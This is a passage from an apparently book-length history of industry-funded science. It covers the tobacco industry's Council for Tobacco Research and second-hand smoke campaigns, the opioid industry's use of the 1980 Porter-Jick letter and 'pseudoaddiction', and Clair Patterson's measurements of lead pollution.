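The fullest defence of the Council is *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, the written testimony of its last scientific director. McAllister, a biochemist, joined the Council in 1983 and was still its paid consultant when he testified for the companies, but most of his figures come from the Council's annual reports and files. Between 1954 and 1999 the Council spent about $317 million on research and awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. They published at least 6,400 articles, mostly in peer-reviewed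 journals. *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* were among the journals that had printed the most Council-funded articles, according to a list he compiled from one year's report.

The industry was having trouble recruiting a director, so it chose a scientific advisory board first. On May 26, 1954, after board member Clarence Cook Little left a meeting for another appointment, the remaining members unanimously agreed that he should be director. Little had been president of the University of Michigan, had founded a leading laboratory for mouse genetics, and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. The associate director, Robert Hockett, had experience more relevant to the industry's needs. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that he had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar companies set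 up in 1943 to fund research that supported their position.

Little had helped to establish that heredity plays a part in cancer, so he had his own reasons, independent of any cigarette company, to study why some people were more susceptible than others. His case is an example of *industrial selection*, in which a firm biases a field by funding honest researchers whose methods already favour it, so that they come to dominate. In tobacco research, they never dominated because other funders supported different work.

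Scientists applied to the Council with their own proposals, the board rated them, and the scientific director nearly always followed its advice. From about 1970 the Council also commissioned research under contract. About $12 million of the $15 million it spent this way went to experiments in which mice inhaled smoke. Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, objected in a 1977 letter that contract research "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". The Council's chairman replied that the board scrutinised contracts in the same way as grants. Heimann's letter suggests that at least one senior executive took the promise of independence seriously, or thought it worth protecting.

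### Projects chosen by lawyers

According to a finding reproduced in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, the advisory board did not screen a separate category of research that went out under the Council's name. The companies' chief lawyers directed this research with outside law firms. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that lawyers began making many of the Council's funding decisions in 1966, and that special-project awards totalled at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991.

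That is less than a twentieth of what the Council spent through its ordinary programme, so the board did oversee most of the money. The smaller sum paid for special projects, which Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in 1978 were designed to find scientists and doctors who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or before legislatures. Law firms also paid directly for research on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets, any of which might give a jury another explanation for a smoker's illness.

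Putting lawyers in charge could also shield research from disclosure in court, since communications between a company and its lawyers are often exempt. Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies for this reason. In a 1986 memo, one of them advised British American Tobacco to "cease producing information" abroad that would help people suing the company.

### How sound research could distract

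Suppose a tobacco company pays for a study which finds that a certain gene doubles the risk of lung cancer. The finding may be true and useful to doctors, but it does not change how dangerous smoking is. A smoker who reads about it may still conclude that the matter is complicated, and the company can cite the study as proof that it is looking for answers. Good research achieves both effects better than bad research, because a careless study would embarrass the sponsor.

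The gene could clear cigarettes of blame only if it also made people smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who advised British tobacco manufacturers, raised this possibility in the 1950s. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what it would require. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene, *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, and *R* the factor by which it multiplies the risk of cancer. If smoking itself does nothing, the risk to smokers relative to non-smokers is

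[1 + *p*₁(*R* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*R* − 1)].

This ratio cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *R* is. To explain why smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. Research on heredity and cancer could continue for decades without testing Fisher's idea unless it also recorded who smoked.

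Bero suggests several reasons for the industry to fund research that had little to do with tobacco, including good publicity, credibility and distraction. When deciding whether to fund a project, Philip Morris considered whether it would enhance the company's credibility. Universities received money for worthwhile research, and funding it let the companies act as patrons of science.

### Were the grantees free to publish?

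The Council promised its grantees "the greatest freedom, without domination of any kind". McAllister testified that this remained its policy for 45 years, and that as far as he knew no grantee had ever complained of interference. The published work supports him. One grantee, Peter Knapp of Boston University, described heavy smokers as "true addicts" in 1963, 25 years before a Surgeon General's report reached a similar conclusion. Other grantees found stronger statistical links between smoking and disease, or ways smoke might cause emphysema. The Council summarised such papers in its annual reports.

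SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* argues that the Council did not need to interfere, because it could choose scientists friendly to the industry and dependent on its grants. That may describe some of them, but it is hard to reconcile with Knapp, or with the grantee whose nicotine research was reported in *The New York Times* in 1995. That grantee's laboratory received about $500,000 from the Council between 1990 and 1999.

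The defence is weaker for contract research. McAllister conceded that the contracts gave the Council the right to approve publication, though he did not see how it could have stopped a determined author. Hockett told one contractor in 1972 that the Council kept "a limited control over the timing" of papers, to prevent premature conclusions. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke under contract, later said that the Council had pressed him not to call the growths he found cancer. He did publish, and in 1973 the board decided not to extend his contract.

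Companies had more control over their own laboratories. Philip Morris bought one in Germany in 1970, and according to Bero, the company's executives decided which results to circulate. They did not publish studies indicating that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and these findings never reached the Council.

Even complete freedom for grantees would not have made the companies' public statements honest. In 1970 the Council's publicists drafted a press release titled "Studies Raise Questions About Smoking As Health Hazard", which listed studies the Council had supported. McAllister could not establish whether anyone outside the Council received it. He defended it by saying that it did not dispute a link between smoking and disease, only whether smoking "has actually been shown" to be a hazard. Although Knapp and others were free to publish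 the opposite, the industry could leave their work out of its public statements.

### Scientists agreed long before the public did

The companies could not stop others from funding research. In a study that began in 1952, the American Cancer Society asked nearly 188,000 men about their smoking and then tracked their deaths. Recording the men's habits first removed the worry that cancer patients might remember theirs differently. The Medical Research Council funded a similar study of British doctors. Both studies found much higher death rates from lung cancer among smokers.

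In 1962 the Surgeon General appointed a committee of ten to review the evidence, after letting the industry and health organisations object to candidates. The committee concluded in its January 1964 report that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. Kessler treats this report as the point at which a scientific consensus existed.

Fourteen years passed between the studies of 1950 and that report, whereas lead in gasoline went without a comparable challenge for about 40 years. Smoking was challenged sooner because independent researchers could study it more easily, not because either industry was more virtuous. Any researcher with access to a hospital ward could ask patients whether they smoked, and several public bodies and charities were willing to fund the work. Measuring lead required unusual skill and clean laboratories, nearly everyone had been exposed, and government had left the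 research to the manufacturers. Kehoe's sponsors had needed only one laboratory, while the tobacco companies lost the scientific argument despite funding 1,200 scientists.

The companies lost the public argument much more slowly. Gallup found that about half of American adults accepted in 1960 that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and about seven in ten did in 1969. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The companies paid the Institute more than $600 million over four decades, nearly twice what the Council spent on research. A senior Philip Morris executive said the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

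### Second-hand smoke

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that second-hand smoke was associated with lung cancer. This finding threatened the industry in a new way, because smokers could no longer claim to be risking only their own health. It was also easier to dispute, because the effect was small. A large European study later found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16 per cent higher risk, a ratio of 1.16. Small errors might produce a ratio of that size, though they could never have produced Doll and Hill's ratio of 14.

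One such error is misclassification. Some people who tell researchers they have never smoked are lying or have forgotten, and smokers tend to marry smokers. A few hidden smokers in a study could therefore make a spouse's smoke look dangerous when the real cause was their own. Epidemiologists had to take this possibility seriously whoever raised it, but the industry went looking for data to support it. Bero describes a Japanese study managed by the companies' law firm, Covington & Burling, and supervised by an industry scientist. Local investigators represented the study in public. The results appeared in 1995 with an industry consultant as the sole author. He acknowledged money from tobacco companies but not the role of their lawyers and scientist. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had not known about the publication. He still had the original data, and showed that the article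 had left out some of it and that including it changed the conclusion.

The industry had planned for this kind of dispute before Hirayama's paper. In 1978 a polling firm advised the Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. By 1988 Philip Morris was proposing teams of scientists in several parts of the world, organised with help from American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that Covington & Burling passed fees to consultants from five countries in the region. The companies encouraged the consultants to seek research assignments from governments to make the group more credible. The consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990.

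Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard also founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, on much the same plan as the Council. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by its scientific advisers and $4.0 million to projects approved by company executives. Seventy per cent of the advisers' projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while nearly two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke. Most of these second-hand smoke projects measured how much smoke people encountered, not what it did to them. The division makes sense if the Center wanted independent science for its reputation and its own choice of data for hearings. One study from the executives' set concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean where people smoked moderately, but a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it.

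The companies reached medical journals partly through conferences. Bero and colleagues found published proceedings from 11 symposia on passive smoking held between 1965 and 1993, six of them in special issues of medical journals. None had gone through peer review. The tobacco industry or its affiliates had sponsored six, and two of those did not acknowledge it. Only 22 per cent of the symposium articles disclosed who had funded them, compared with 60 per cent of a sample of ordinary journal articles. Companies then cited the proceedings to regulators alongside ordinary research. (Comparisons of published reviews later showed how closely their conclusions followed industry ties.)

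Landman and Glantz (2009) attribute a delay of two and a half years in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) assessment of second-hand smoke to political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris designed. Bero, a critic of the industry, writes that some of the industry's objections were valid and that the EPA improved its report in response. The EPA still classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen in 1992.

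### What the documents and the judgment established

Most of this is known only because the companies' internal documents became public. Whistle-blowers released some in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the companies' settlements with Minnesota and with the attorneys general of 46 states opened millions more. The 46-state settlement also dissolved the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the indoor air centre. Historians can now use the documents to compare what executives wrote to one another with what they told the public in the same year.

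The federal government then used the tobacco companies' internal documents to sue them under a law written against organised crime. The trial before Judge Gladys Kessler lasted nine months, with nearly 14,000 exhibits and testimony from 84 witnesses in person and 162 in writing. In August 2006 she found that the manufacturers had conspired for some 50 years to deceive the public about smoking and disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. She ruled that the government had proved fraud in most, but not all, of the areas it alleged.

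The most detailed short account of Kessler's findings comes from the Department of Justice, which had won the case and was asking the Supreme Court to let the result stand. A better reason to trust the findings is that the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they disagreed with them but were not challenging any of them. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) upheld the manufacturers' liability. It dropped the Council and the Tobacco Institute from the case because they no longer existed and, like Kessler, refused the government's demand that the companies give up their profits.

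The judgment established that executives had made statements they knew to be false, and that lawyers had directed some of the research behind those statements. It did not find that the Council's 1,200 grantees had taken part in a fraud, and most of them probably did not know what the special projects were for. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the Council or the indoor air centre, and ordered them to publish corrections and keep their documents online. Litigation delayed the corrections in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

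### Nicotine research since the judgment

Philip Morris had already started another programme for outside scientists in 2000. Like the indoor air centre, it had external reviewers, an advisory board, and an anonymous internal committee that approved projects. Three of the six advisory board members had been affiliated with that centre. In 2004, after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged funding from the programme, a society of tobacco researchers issued a statement, which Hedley (2004) published on its behalf in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*.

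The dispute has since moved to products that companies present as alternatives to cigarettes, such as heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which had separated from the American company in 2008, pledged about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The two ended their relationship in 2023. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bath published an analysis of leaked company documents. The documents suggest that the company's Japanese affiliate paid for a Kyoto University study of smoking cessation through a contract research firm, with no public record of its involvement. If that is right, the company was still hiding its funding decades after the Japanese study of smokers' spouses.

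Several journals no longer accept research funded by the tobacco industry. Tobacco in Australia lists those of the American Thoracic Society (since 1995), *PLOS Medicine* (2010), and *BMJ* and *Tobacco Control* (2013). It also cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76 per cent reached conclusions that suited the industry and none reached unfavourable ones. Other outlets still accept industry research. In *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*, the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative objects to companies sponsoring whole journal issues and presenting their research at tobacco-control conferences. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* treats the presence of Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco at scientific events as part of the industry's long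 effort to look credible.

Opponents of cooperation with the industry and supporters of its research can both be right. Opponents point to the industry's record. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document showing that companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew to be ineffective, partly to gain credibility with governments and access to them. Supporters answer that the new products may be much less harmful than cigarettes, and that smokers lose if nobody will look at evidence in favour of these products.

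Regulators cannot adopt the journals' rule, because American law requires manufacturers to supply evidence when they apply to sell a new nicotine product. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration authorised 20 ZYN nicotine pouch products, which are made by a subsidiary of Philip Morris International. The agency can demand the underlying data, inspect the laboratories and refuse the application. A journal's reviewers usually see only the manuscript, so they have more reason to care who funded the research.

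## Prescription opioids: how thin evidence became accepted fact

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had similar powers over medicines when it approved OxyContin in December 1995, and Purdue had to submit evidence that the tablets relieved pain. To sell them widely, the company also had to persuade doctors that someone with arthritis or a bad back could take an opioid for months with little danger of addiction. The evidence for this came mostly from short articles already in medical journals, which no regulator had to approve, and the most famous of these was a five-sentence letter.

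### Four addictions in 11,882 patients

On January 10, 1980, *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who worked for a drug surveillance programme at Boston University Medical Center. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reproduces it in full. Porter and Jick had checked their files on 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four cases of "reasonably well-documented addiction" and considered only one major. Two of the four patients had taken meperidine, one hydromorphone, and one Percodan, which contains the same drug as OxyContin. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of addiction.

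Four in 11,882 is 0.034 per cent, or about one patient in 2,970. Later writers often misreport these findings. CBS News reported in 2017 that nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs, which would make addiction less than a third as common as Porter and Jick found. Rutgers University's *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* gives two cases of addiction instead of four. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of how opioids reach the brain, says the four patients became addicted after they left hospital. This last mistake is the most serious, because it presents the letter as evidence about what happened to patients after discharge, which Porter and Jick did not report.

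The figure is low even allowing for chance. With four observed cases, the true expected number in a group this size could easily be ten, which is still fewer than one patient in a thousand. The problem is what the letter counted. Its 11,882 patients included some who took a single dose as well as some who took the drug for weeks. Porter and Jick did not give doses or lengths of treatment, or explain how they recognised addiction. Jick told the Associated Press, in an interview that CBS News published, that the letter concerned people who received opioids in hospital for a short time and had no bearing on long-term use at home.

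The share of patients who become addicted can depend heavily on the length of treatment. If the average patient took the drug for one week, and every further week carried the same risk, the share addicted after a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00034)^52, or about 1.7 per cent. That is about fifty times the rate in the letter, and above the "less than 1 percent" in Purdue's promotional material. The weekly risk might instead rise as the body adapts to the drug, or fall once the most vulnerable patients have become addicted, and the letter does not contain the data needed to tell which.

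Addiction is also harder to see in a hospital. Nurses hand out the doses, so a patient cannot finish a month's supply in a fortnight or visit a second doctor for more. If one patient in ten had become addicted a month after going home, Porter and Jick could still have counted four cases. They would have published the same letter whether long-term treatment was safe or dangerous, and so it should not have changed anyone's opinion on that question. (A 2015 review of 38 studies of chronic-pain patients, which Rutgers summarises, put average addiction rates between 8 and 12 per cent.)

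### The citations

Jick told the journalist Sam Quinones that the letter attracted no attention in the 1980s. It became better known in the 1990s. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, searched for every citation of the letter up to March 2017 and found 608, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters the journal printed at about the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author had described the letter's conclusions.

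Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2 per cent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 per cent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One author wrote in 1998 that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", and another assumed in 1994 that the letter's patients had cancer. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

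Porter and Jick wrote the letter independently of the industry, and Jick later testified for the government in a lawsuit over the marketing of pain drugs. But the industry amplified it, a strategy known as *selective sharing*, in which a sponsor promotes genuine independent results that suit it. Gupta and colleagues found that a 1998 Purdue template letter cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had been treated. An FDA filing for Roxicodone, another oxycodone tablet, listed Porter and Jick's letter as a reference but never discussed it. An OxyContin commercial put the rate of addiction among patients treated by doctors at "much less than 1%".

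That figure sounds more cautious than the letter, since 1 per cent of 11,882 patients is 119 and Porter and Jick found four. The commercial misled people because its audience would take the drug at home.

Academics with nothing to sell also kept the letter in circulation. Authors who need a reference for a claim everyone in their field believes can copy one from the last paper on the subject, and this one was inconvenient to check. The journal did not put its full archive online until 2010, according to *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, an encyclopedia article on the letter. In 2001, *Time* magazine called the letter a "landmark study".

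CBS News quotes David Juurlink, who led the citation analysis, as saying it is difficult to overstate the letter's role. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (2017), Becker and Fiellin thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on patient care. Leung and colleagues measured what authors wrote, not what doctors prescribed, and part of the 1996 jump in citations may have occurred because more was being written about chronic pain generally. Becker and Fiellin are probably right, because anyone who wanted to play down addiction had other articles to cite.

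### Burn units, 38 patients and a teenager with leukaemia

A 1982 survey of American burn units by Perry and Heidrich found no addiction among 10,000 patients. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* describes the survey and Porter and Jick's letter as the basis of Purdue's "less than 1 percent" figure. Like the letter, the survey covered hospital patients, so it could not show what happened to people who took opioids at home for months.

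In 1986, the pain specialists Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley came closer to the right question when they reported on 38 of their patients who had taken opioids long-term for pain not caused by cancer. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* says they found no abuse, while *The opioid epidemic* says two patients misused their drugs. Portenoy and Foley reported that managing the treatment became a problem in two patients, both with a history of drug abuse, so a reader who counted only patients without such a history could conclude that there was no abuse.

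Two in 38 is 5 per cent, but with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and it was a retrospective review of patients whom the researchers themselves had chosen to treat this way. It was a reasonable argument for further research and for not ruling out opioids in every such case, but it could not support a claim that addiction was rare among the millions of people whom ordinary doctors would go on to treat.

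Doctors who trusted these articles would expect addiction to be unlikely. The term "pseudoaddiction" gave them another explanation when a patient seemed addicted anyway. David Weissman and David Haddox introduced it in 1989 in a report on one patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia who was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) recounts that he was at first allowed 5 milligrams of morphine every four to six hours, and that after a few days he was asking for doses early, requesting particular opioids by name, and moaning and grimacing. Weissman and Haddox argued that he was behaving like an addict because his doctors were undertreating his pain, and that they should win his trust and give him adequate doses on time.

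They may well have been right about this patient, but when doctors applied the idea to people with chronic pain, they had difficulty telling pseudoaddiction from addiction. In 2003 one group of researchers proposed the same 12 criteria for both. A patient who met at least three was addicted if the behaviour had nothing to do with pain, and pseudoaddicted if it was an attempt to control pain. The diagnosis therefore depended on the patient's own account of why he wanted the drug. Some writers also held that a positive drug screen did not reliably prove addiction.

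Supporters of pseudoaddiction also suggested testing for it by giving the patient more opioids and seeing whether the drug-seeking stopped. But an addicted patient who receives more of the drug also stops seeking it, at least for a while. The test would usually point to pseudoaddiction either way, and a doctor who relied on it would raise the dose of addicted patients.

Greene and Chambers searched the medical literature in November 2013 and found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction. None had tested whether it existed. Of these articles, 206 accepted the concept without adding an argument of their own. Of the other 18, 12 supported it and six questioned it or treated it as a social label. Four of the 12 supporting articles disclosed funding from drug companies, and none of the other six did. If the four funded articles had been spread at random among the 18, all four would have been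 supporting articles about one time in six, so this split is weak evidence of bias. The 206 articles matter more, because most disclosed no industry money and still repeated an untested idea.

Some who had promoted the concept later stopped defending it. In 2011 Steven Passik and colleagues, who had treated it as genuine, wrote that use of the term had "expanded beyond the scope initially intended". Many pain specialists had also learned from clinical experience that raising the dose was often not the best way to reduce pain.

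### A sentence on the label

Purdue had one argument that applied only to OxyContin. The label the FDA approved in 1995 included the statement that delayed absorption, as provided by the tablets, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory was plausible because people who abuse opioids generally want a sudden rush, and a tablet that releases its contents over 12 hours should not provide one.

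Purdue had not tested this in a clinical trial, and the sentence does not identify who held the belief. The theory also depended on people swallowing the tablet whole. Anyone who crushed it got the entire dose at once, and an OxyContin tablet could contain far more oxycodone than an ordinary one because it had to last 12 hours.

A sceptical doctor could answer a salesman who quoted Porter and Jick by saying that the two researchers might be wrong. The label was harder to dismiss because a government agency had approved it. According to *Recent advances in acute pain management*, the industry told doctors in its marketing that the formulation of OxyContin prevented misuse, which goes well beyond what the label claimed. The FDA had Purdue remove the sentence from the label in 2001, after abuse of the drug had become widespread. Curtis Wright, who had overseen the agency's review, later went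 to work for Purdue. Many people find this suspicious, though it does not prove that he did the company any favours in 1995.

### Speakers, societies and patient groups

Doctors are wary of salespeople, so manufacturers also paid other doctors to speak. Art Van Zee, a Virginia doctor who campaigned against OxyContin, wrote in 2009 that Purdue held more than 40 conferences on pain between 1996 and 2001. More than 5,000 doctors, nurses and pharmacists attended at the company's expense, and Purdue recruited and trained some of them for its speakers' bureau. Doctors at the speakers' bureau talks heard the opinion of a colleague who may have held it before Purdue offered any money.

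The companies also supported courses that doctors take to keep their licences. Gupta and colleagues describe one, sponsored by several manufacturers, that taught family doctors and pain specialists to use the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire meant to identify patients likely to misuse the drugs. Such a tool advises caution but is still useful to manufacturers, because doctors who believe it can identify risky patients will feel safer prescribing to everyone else. Later evaluations found that such questionnaires had limited ability to predict addiction. Lynn Webster, who helped develop the tool, wrote treatment guidelines that promoted screening. In 2013 he was both president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine and a paid adviser to the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt.

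The same few people often filled several roles. Haddox, who had helped invent pseudoaddiction, chaired the committee that wrote the 1996 statement in which two pain societies endorsed opioids for chronic pain. Portenoy advised the committee, and Haddox later became a Purdue executive. A family doctor who read the articles, attended a course and then consulted the societies' statement might think three independent sources agreed, when all three came from much the same group. Readers could not always find out who was paying the group's members. David Fishbain, for example, had been an expert witness for Purdue but did not disclose this in a 2008 article that played down the risk of addiction.

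Patient groups also received money. In February 2018 the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee reported that Purdue and four other manufacturers had given nearly $9 million to 14 advocacy groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. In December 2020 the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee put opioid manufacturers' payments to ten such organisations since 1997 at about $65 million. *Case Study Reveals How Industry Groups Promoted Opioid Narratives to Veterans* (2026) describes drug companies funding veterans' advocacy campaigns that encouraged opioid prescribing and played down the risk of addiction.

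These payments do not show that the groups changed their views for money. People in severe pain had good reasons to want opioids, and a manufacturer would naturally give to organisations that already agreed with it. This is industrial selection again, applied to advocates instead of researchers. The money still mattered because it let one side hire staff, print guides for patients and send people to testify.

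International guidelines also came under suspicion. In May 2019 two members of Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published a report accusing Purdue of influencing the World Health Organization (WHO) through groups and experts it funded. Later that year WHO withdrew its 2011 guide to national policy on controlled medicines and its 2012 guideline on treating persistent pain in children. It cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also address concerns about experts' conflicts of interest, but it did not concede that Purdue had shaped the text. Some palliative-care doctors feared the decision would make morphine even harder to get in poor countries, where many people die without any.

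By 2014, organisations with no stake in the matter were repeating the industry's claims. That year, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid use disorder, citing Weissman and Haddox's report on the boy with leukaemia. Gupta and colleagues think the network may not have known how little evidence supported the concept.

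### Two guilty pleas and a settlement

In 2007, a Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. The company admitted that employees had marketed the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. This conviction is the most relevant to the industry's reassurances about opioids because it concerned what doctors were told about the risk.

Purdue pleaded guilty again in November 2020, to three felonies committed between 2007 and 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of supplying people with no medical need, and misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to stop this. It also paid doctors through its speaker programme to prescribe more, and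 paid an electronic health-record company for the same purpose. Purdue admitted that some of its speaker fees were kickbacks, though such fees can be legitimate payment for a doctor's honest opinion.

Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on April 28, 2026, and called its conduct "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". The Justice Department announced penalties of more than $5 billion, consisting of a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. The government agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture to Purdue's settlement with states, local governments and tribes. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) reports that the federal government will receive only the remaining $225 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals in the second case.

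The sentence cleared the way for a bankruptcy settlement worth at least $7.4 billion. NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* reports that a new company, Knoa Pharma, replaced Purdue to put its resources towards the opioid crisis. The Sackler family, who owned Purdue, is to pay at least $6.5 billion of the settlement over 15 years. The family received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, though nearly half went on taxes. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the settlement by five votes to four because it protected the Sacklers even from people who had not agreed to it. Butler Eagle's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026) puts the value of all opioid settlements since 2019 at $57.8 billion.

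Litigation against other companies has continued. In October 2026 the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a federal lawsuit over its opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). Governments spent about $3.7 billion of settlement money in 2025, and Pattani (2026), in *Local Governments Are Winning Opioid Settlements. How Do They Spend the Money?*, found that not all of it was spent on preventing overdoses.

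Historians will probably gain most from the documents. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* reports that the opioid archive run by two universities held more than 6 million documents, with a collection of about 4 million from the manufacturer Endo still growing. Purdue's settlement requires the release of about 30 million more. Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* describes a 14-member board that will oversee the release and estimates the collection at 100 million pages. Much of the evidence about what Purdue's managers thought of the science has therefore not been studied, and it may change this account.

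### Undertreated pain and the later deaths

Industry did not invent the campaign to treat pain more seriously. According to *At a Crossroads*, the medical community turned its attention to undertreated pain in the 1980s and 1990s, and doctors began to ask why they reserved opioids for people with cancer. Greene and Chambers, severe critics of pseudoaddiction, accept that pain was a significant and undertreated problem. In 2000 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued standards that encouraged staff to measure pain on a scale. A doctor who followed them had to respond to a high score, and prescribing OxyContin was an easy way to do so.

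Many of the doctors who promoted opioids were sincere. They had watched patients suffer because colleagues feared addiction, and they had seen some improve on opioids. They also had few long studies to consult. The first year-long randomised trial comparing opioids with other painkillers for chronic pain appeared only in 2018. Portenoy took industry money for much of his research, but he told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2012 that, by the standards of that year, he had taught misinformation. He could have been sincere throughout, and his lectures would still have served the companies.

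Sincerity does not excuse how the field handled its evidence. Pain specialists could have followed their own patients for a few years and counted how many became addicted. Manufacturers, who had far more money, could have paid for such a study before telling doctors that addiction was rare.

The industry's defenders also point out that most of the later deaths involved illegal drugs. More than 900,000 Americans have died of opioid overdoses since 1999. Butler Eagle reports that prescription opioids drove the deaths at first, then heroin, and then fentanyl, which has killed the most. It would be wrong to blame all of these deaths on a letter, a label or a company, and it is disputed how many of the people who died started with a prescription. *At a Crossroads* reports that some patients moved from prescribed opioids to heroin, and the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration said at Purdue's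 sentencing that the prescription epidemic "directly paved the way" for fentanyl. But many users never had a prescription of their own.

The early deaths are easier to attribute. Greene and Chambers report that fatal overdoses rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010, before illegal fentanyl had spread widely. Most of the pills people misused in those years originally came from a doctor's legal prescription.

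## The outside measurements that ended the reassurance

Until the 1960s, nobody had tested Kehoe's claims about lead with money and methods the industry did not control. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with no background in medicine, then did so. While he was measuring the age of the Earth, stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He also found more lead in soil and ice than geological theory predicted. Patterson wanted to know where the lead came from, though Needleman observes that another scientist might have solved the contamination problem and forgotten about it.

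He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where the staff wore gowns and masks. He also had a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough quantities of lead to understand the additive's effects. This partly excuses the scientists of 1925, but not those who still relied on Kehoe's measurements once better instruments existed.

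### Typical lead and natural lead

Patterson asked how much lead there would be in the air, and in people, if nobody had ever mined it. In 1965 he had to infer the answer from other metals, such as calcium, barium and mercury, whose relative amounts in people and their surroundings follow regular patterns. According to Nriagu, Patterson estimated that pre-industrial air contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained about 1 microgram per cubic metre, or about 2,000 times as much.

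Caltech's *Lead*, an article of October 1965, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed each day. In a natural environment it would be about 1 microgram from food and almost nothing from water or air. A city dweller of the 1960s absorbed about 20 micrograms from food, 1 from water and 10 from air, roughly 30 times the natural amount. Patterson put the lead stored in a typical American's body at about 100 times the natural level. (Later accounts say 600 or even 1,000 times.)

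Patterson could also show where much of the lead came from. Lead atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, and their proportions differ from one ore deposit to another. He and two colleagues found the same proportions in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen. Lead that settled on the ocean floor near California in prehistoric times had different proportions.

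The US Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored this research. Patterson also received oil industry money through a large contract with the American Petroleum Institute.

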